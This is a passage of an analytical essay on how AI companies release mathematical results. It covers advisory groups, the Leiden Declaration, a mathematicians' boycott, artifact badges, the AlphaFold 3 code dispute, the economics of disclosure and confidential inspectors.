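AGMAI had also asked labs to release significant results as soon as possible, so OpenAI can fairly blame haste for some of the bad writing and missing Lean proofs. But haste doesn't explain why it didn't name the model or list the problems, since doing so would have taken very little work.

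OpenAI refused to stop, saying that testing unreleased models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists and that it is working to release this model. That is a good reason to test models but a weaker one for testing them on other people's open problems, because First Proof had already shown that a company can learn a lot from problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published.

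### Declarations, a boycott and a sanction

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June before the largest releases, asks more of mathematicians than of companies. It calls on mathematicians to disclose the software and computing they use, credit the sources of their ideas, and keep publishing in peer-reviewed venues. It suggests that professional organizations might require a human description of the central arguments in a computer-generated proof, or a formal proof where appropriate. The declaration also calls on companies that work with mathematicians to meet the same standards and let employees speak openly about corporate policy. It doesn't call for counting failed attempts, so it would help readers judge a model less than AGMAI's advice would.

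The declaration also states that credit and responsibility belong only to people. In August OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of its ten results but argued that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. This disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because if authors disclose their tools as the declaration calls for, readers can still learn what the AI did, whoever's name is on the paper.

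The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) wants mathematicians to separate more fully from AI. AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026) explains that members publicly promise not to work for AI companies or publish text generated by AI models. They can also promise not to use AI in their core mathematical work. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reports that the association had 1,008 members on 21 October, of whom 654 do their research without AI.

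On 7 October the association urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and says that OpenAI ignored the central premise of AGMAI's advice. But Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had released the results on AGMAI's recommendation. Both accounts are partly right, because AGMAI wanted OpenAI to publish the results it already had and to stop producing more.

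Aaronson, who objected to the boycott, called the results "treasures from Aladdin's cave" and listed those he planned to follow over the coming weeks. András Juhász of Oxford takes a similar view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He thinks mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but not preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working. His aim is more public knowledge and understanding, whoever makes the discoveries.

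Hairer's reasons for advising the labs are more tactical. He argues that mathematicians had complained about how companies released results, so it would be odd to refuse when a company asked how to do better. Refusing would also let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi questioned whether the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics to teach them the usual standards. OpenAI had the advice in writing but still withheld the model's name and the list of problems from its October release, which supports Buzzi on those two points.

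A boycott would deprive a company of people who can explain a theorem, place it in the literature and say that it matters. The company could still establish that the theorem is true, because Lean can do most of the verification. Unformalized papers would also have fewer readers, and these papers are the most likely to contain mistakes.

Gamburd proposes withholding acceptance of proofs as a sanction. He observes that publication used to announce a result, identify its contributors and show that somebody understood it, all at once. Mathematicians can't credibly deny the truth of a theorem that several independent checkers have accepted, but they can refuse to treat it as finished scholarship, keeping it out of journals and denying it prizes, until the company supplies what is missing. The Clay Mathematics Institute already makes its million-dollar prize conditional on publication, a two-year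 wait and general acceptance, but this gives it little hold over OpenAI, which is not claiming the Navier–Stokes prize. Withholding praise would probably hurt more, because news reports rely on well-known mathematicians to say that a result is important.

### Badges, journal rules and AlphaFold 3

Computer scientists have long dealt with papers whose evidence is a program. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers in its journals and conferences. Its policy *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) separates several questions that a word like "verified" would combine.

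| Badge | What it means |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have put their code or data in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated | Independent reviewers have examined the artifacts, which can remain private |
| Results Reproduced | Another team has obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artifacts |
| Results Replicated | Another team has obtained the main results without those artifacts |

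Publishing a paper's code doesn't mean anyone has tested it, and reviewers can carefully test code that stays private. By analogy, OpenAI's Lean files would earn the badge for availability, but no outside team could earn the badge for reproducing the model's success rate, because that requires access to the model.

Rules about sharing code have little effect unless editors enforce them. In 2011, the journal *Science* began requiring authors to share code. Stodden, Seiler and Ma (2018), in *An empirical analysis of journal policy effectiveness for computational reproducibility*, then tried to obtain the data and code for 204 of its papers. They succeeded for 44% and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26%.

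Editors also sometimes make exceptions. In May 2024 *Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues. The system, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. *Nature* normally expects authors to share code central to their claims, but this paper came with a written outline of the algorithm instead of the code, and a website that gave each user a few predictions a day.

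The website allowed a kind of challenge test, since biologists could submit a protein whose structure they had measured but not published. However, it accepted only a short list of small molecules, so they couldn't test the claims about drugs this way. Roland Dunbrack, one of the paper's reviewers, had asked for the code but not received it. He and other scientists wrote a letter of protest that gathered more than 1,000 signatures. *Nature*'s editors replied that journals should engage with private companies, whose research often goes unpublished.

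Google DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024. It offered the trained weights only to academic researchers who applied for them. By then Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released similar systems, so the delay held up outside checks without keeping competitors away for long. The episode also suggests that protests work best when the protesters are the people a company hopes will use its product. *Nature* could have insisted on the code before publication, when Google DeepMind still needed the journal's approval, but OpenAI's October release didn't need any editor's approval.

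### What a company gains

Companies announce results early to get publicity. The Leiden Declaration criticizes them for seeking attention "on market timelines", before mathematicians can evaluate the work. The incentive is strongest shortly before a company sells shares to the public, because a famous theorem could raise the price, and a correction after the sale would come too late for the buyers. The law discourages this, at least in the United States, where it restricts promotion around a share offering and lets investors sue over misleading statements. A proof that anyone can check in Lean is much safer to advertise than a success rate. Wanting publicity therefore gives a company reason to hide its failures, but it seldom explains why a company would withhold a correct proof.

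Companies hide prompts and reasoning mainly to protect their methods. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it would show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, partly for competitive advantage. A rival could learn from detailed reasoning or even train a model on it. This concern is a weaker excuse for withholding prompts. If a single prompt produced almost every result in October, as OpenAI says, the prompts should be short and easy to publish, though they might still reveal something about how the company instructs its models.

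Competition for priority favours quick publication. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant, VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes. The conjecture says that no circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of an n by n matrix with a number of operations that grows only like a fixed power of n. Such circuits do exist for the determinant. Anthropic proved that the number must grow at least as fast as

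e^(c(log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c, while OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is a weaker bound. Both grow faster than any fixed power of n, so both settle the conjecture. The timing suggests that OpenAI already had most of its proof and saw no point in holding it back to improve it once Anthropic had published.

This kind of race gives outsiders the proof sooner but leaves less time for everything else AGMAI wants. Klowden and Tao compare competition between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side acts hastily because it fears that the others will. A company that spends a month on citations may lose priority to one that doesn't. The companies might all be happy to follow the same rules, but none gains by being the first to do so.

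Writing papers properly also takes a lot of work. If a specialist needed two weeks for each group in the October release, the job would take one person 744 weeks, or more than 14 years. Finding the average result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. AI can do part of the rewriting, so the company would not have to pay for all 14 years, but someone who knows the field still has to judge whether the new version is clear and gives credit fairly.

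Security is the best reason for secrecy where it applies. It can justify hiding an attack on encryption that people use, but not leaving out the prompts for a theorem about the zeta function. The government agencies that reviewed the December findings seem to agree that security can justify hiding such an attack.

### When silence is bad news

Readers often suspect that a company with good evidence would have published it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out when this suspicion is justified. They wrote about sellers who know the quality of their goods, but the argument applies equally to success rates.

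Suppose five companies try the same problems and solve 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% of them. Each can prove its rate at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If they all stay silent, the public assumes each solves 25%, the average.

1. The companies at 35% and 45% do better by revealing their rates.
2. The average for the other three is now 15%, so the company at 25% reveals its rate too.
3. The average for the last two is 10%, so the company at 15% does the same.
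4. Only the company at 5% is still silent, and everyone can work out why.

The argument breaks down if some companies have an innocent reason for silence. Suppose there are two companies at each rate, and a security rule forbids one of each pair from saying anything. The five companies under the rule average 25%. If the free companies at 5% and 15% also stay silent, the average for all seven silent companies is

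(5 × 25 + 5 + 15) / 7 ≈ 20.7%.

Among the companies free to speak, the one at 15% now looks better if it stays silent, while the one at 25% still gains by speaking. So the two weakest of these companies can stay silent, and the public can't tell them from companies that aren't allowed to speak. The public should think slightly less of a silent company, but can't conclude that it is the worst.

Disclosure costs have a similar effect, because a company will not pay to prove that its rate is only a little better than the public assumes. People also have to notice that information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which players who received no information were not suspicious enough, and players with poor results took advantage of this by staying silent.

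The December announcement resembles the example with the security rule. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a reason to hide their methods whether the attacks were devastating or minor, so readers shouldn't treat the missing details as a sign of how strong the attacks are.

The missing list of 4,000 problems looks worse for OpenAI, because a list would be easy to publish and would help other researchers. But the argument also requires that outsiders be able to confirm the list is complete, and they could not. A dishonest company could leave out a thousand failures and look better than an honest one. A company could avoid this problem by publishing the list before its model starts work, as First Proof's organizers did with their ten problems.

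What readers can infer from a missing proof can also change with time. On 6 October, they could infer little from a manuscript's lack of a Lean proof, because OpenAI had hardly had time to formalize everything. If the same manuscript still has no formal proof a year later, and the company has kept formalizing others of similar length, readers would have reason to wonder whether the model tried to formalize it and failed.

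### Inspectors who have to keep secrets

A company with a good reason for secrecy can show the evidence to outsiders who agree to keep it confidential. Reviewers for the ACM's evaluated artifacts badge, for example, can examine code that the public never sees. AI companies have made several similar arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chose the outsiders | What they could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the unit distance proof, 2026 | OpenAI | Their own comments, alongside the proof |
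| AGMAI, 2026 | OpenAI approached some members, and they invited others | Anything except confidential information |
| Review of Anthropic's lattice papers, 2026 | Anthropic showed them to several members of an expert panel | An assessment, on the day the papers came out |
| METR's report on GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI gave access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | A report that OpenAI had to approve |

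AGMAI advises on how to release results and doesn't certify them, but its terms are a useful model. Hairer says members are unpaid, only the nine members take part in the group's discussions, and they have signed nothing limiting their public statements apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical and legal support, so the group doesn't depend on OpenAI for it. Hairer admits that AI companies can ignore the group's advice, and he expects them to try to spin whatever it says for their own publicity.

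METR disclosed that its GPT-5 report needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff because METR had seen sensitive information. It said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers can't tell what METR would have written without this requirement, though the requirement doesn't make the published statements false. Because METR disclosed it, readers can at least take it into account.

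The choice of inspectors matters most when a company can keep unfavourable reports secret. Suppose an inspector wrongly approves a flawed result 10% of the time. A company that quietly consults five such inspectors, whose mistakes are independent, will get at least one approval for a flawed result with probability

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If a company hired five inspectors and released only one honest, favourable report, the public would never learn about the other four. To prevent this, the company should name its inspectors in advance and agree that each will publish a verdict by a fixed date. If the company needs to remove a secret from a report, the inspector should say that something is missing and whether what was removed would have changed the conclusion.

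If inspectors say only that they find a claim credible, readers have to rely on the inspectors' reputations. The inspectors could instead report the test and its result, for example that they generated 20 random keys and the company recovered all of them within an hour. This would not reveal how the attack works, but it would reveal which system the attack breaks unless the inspectors left out the type of key.
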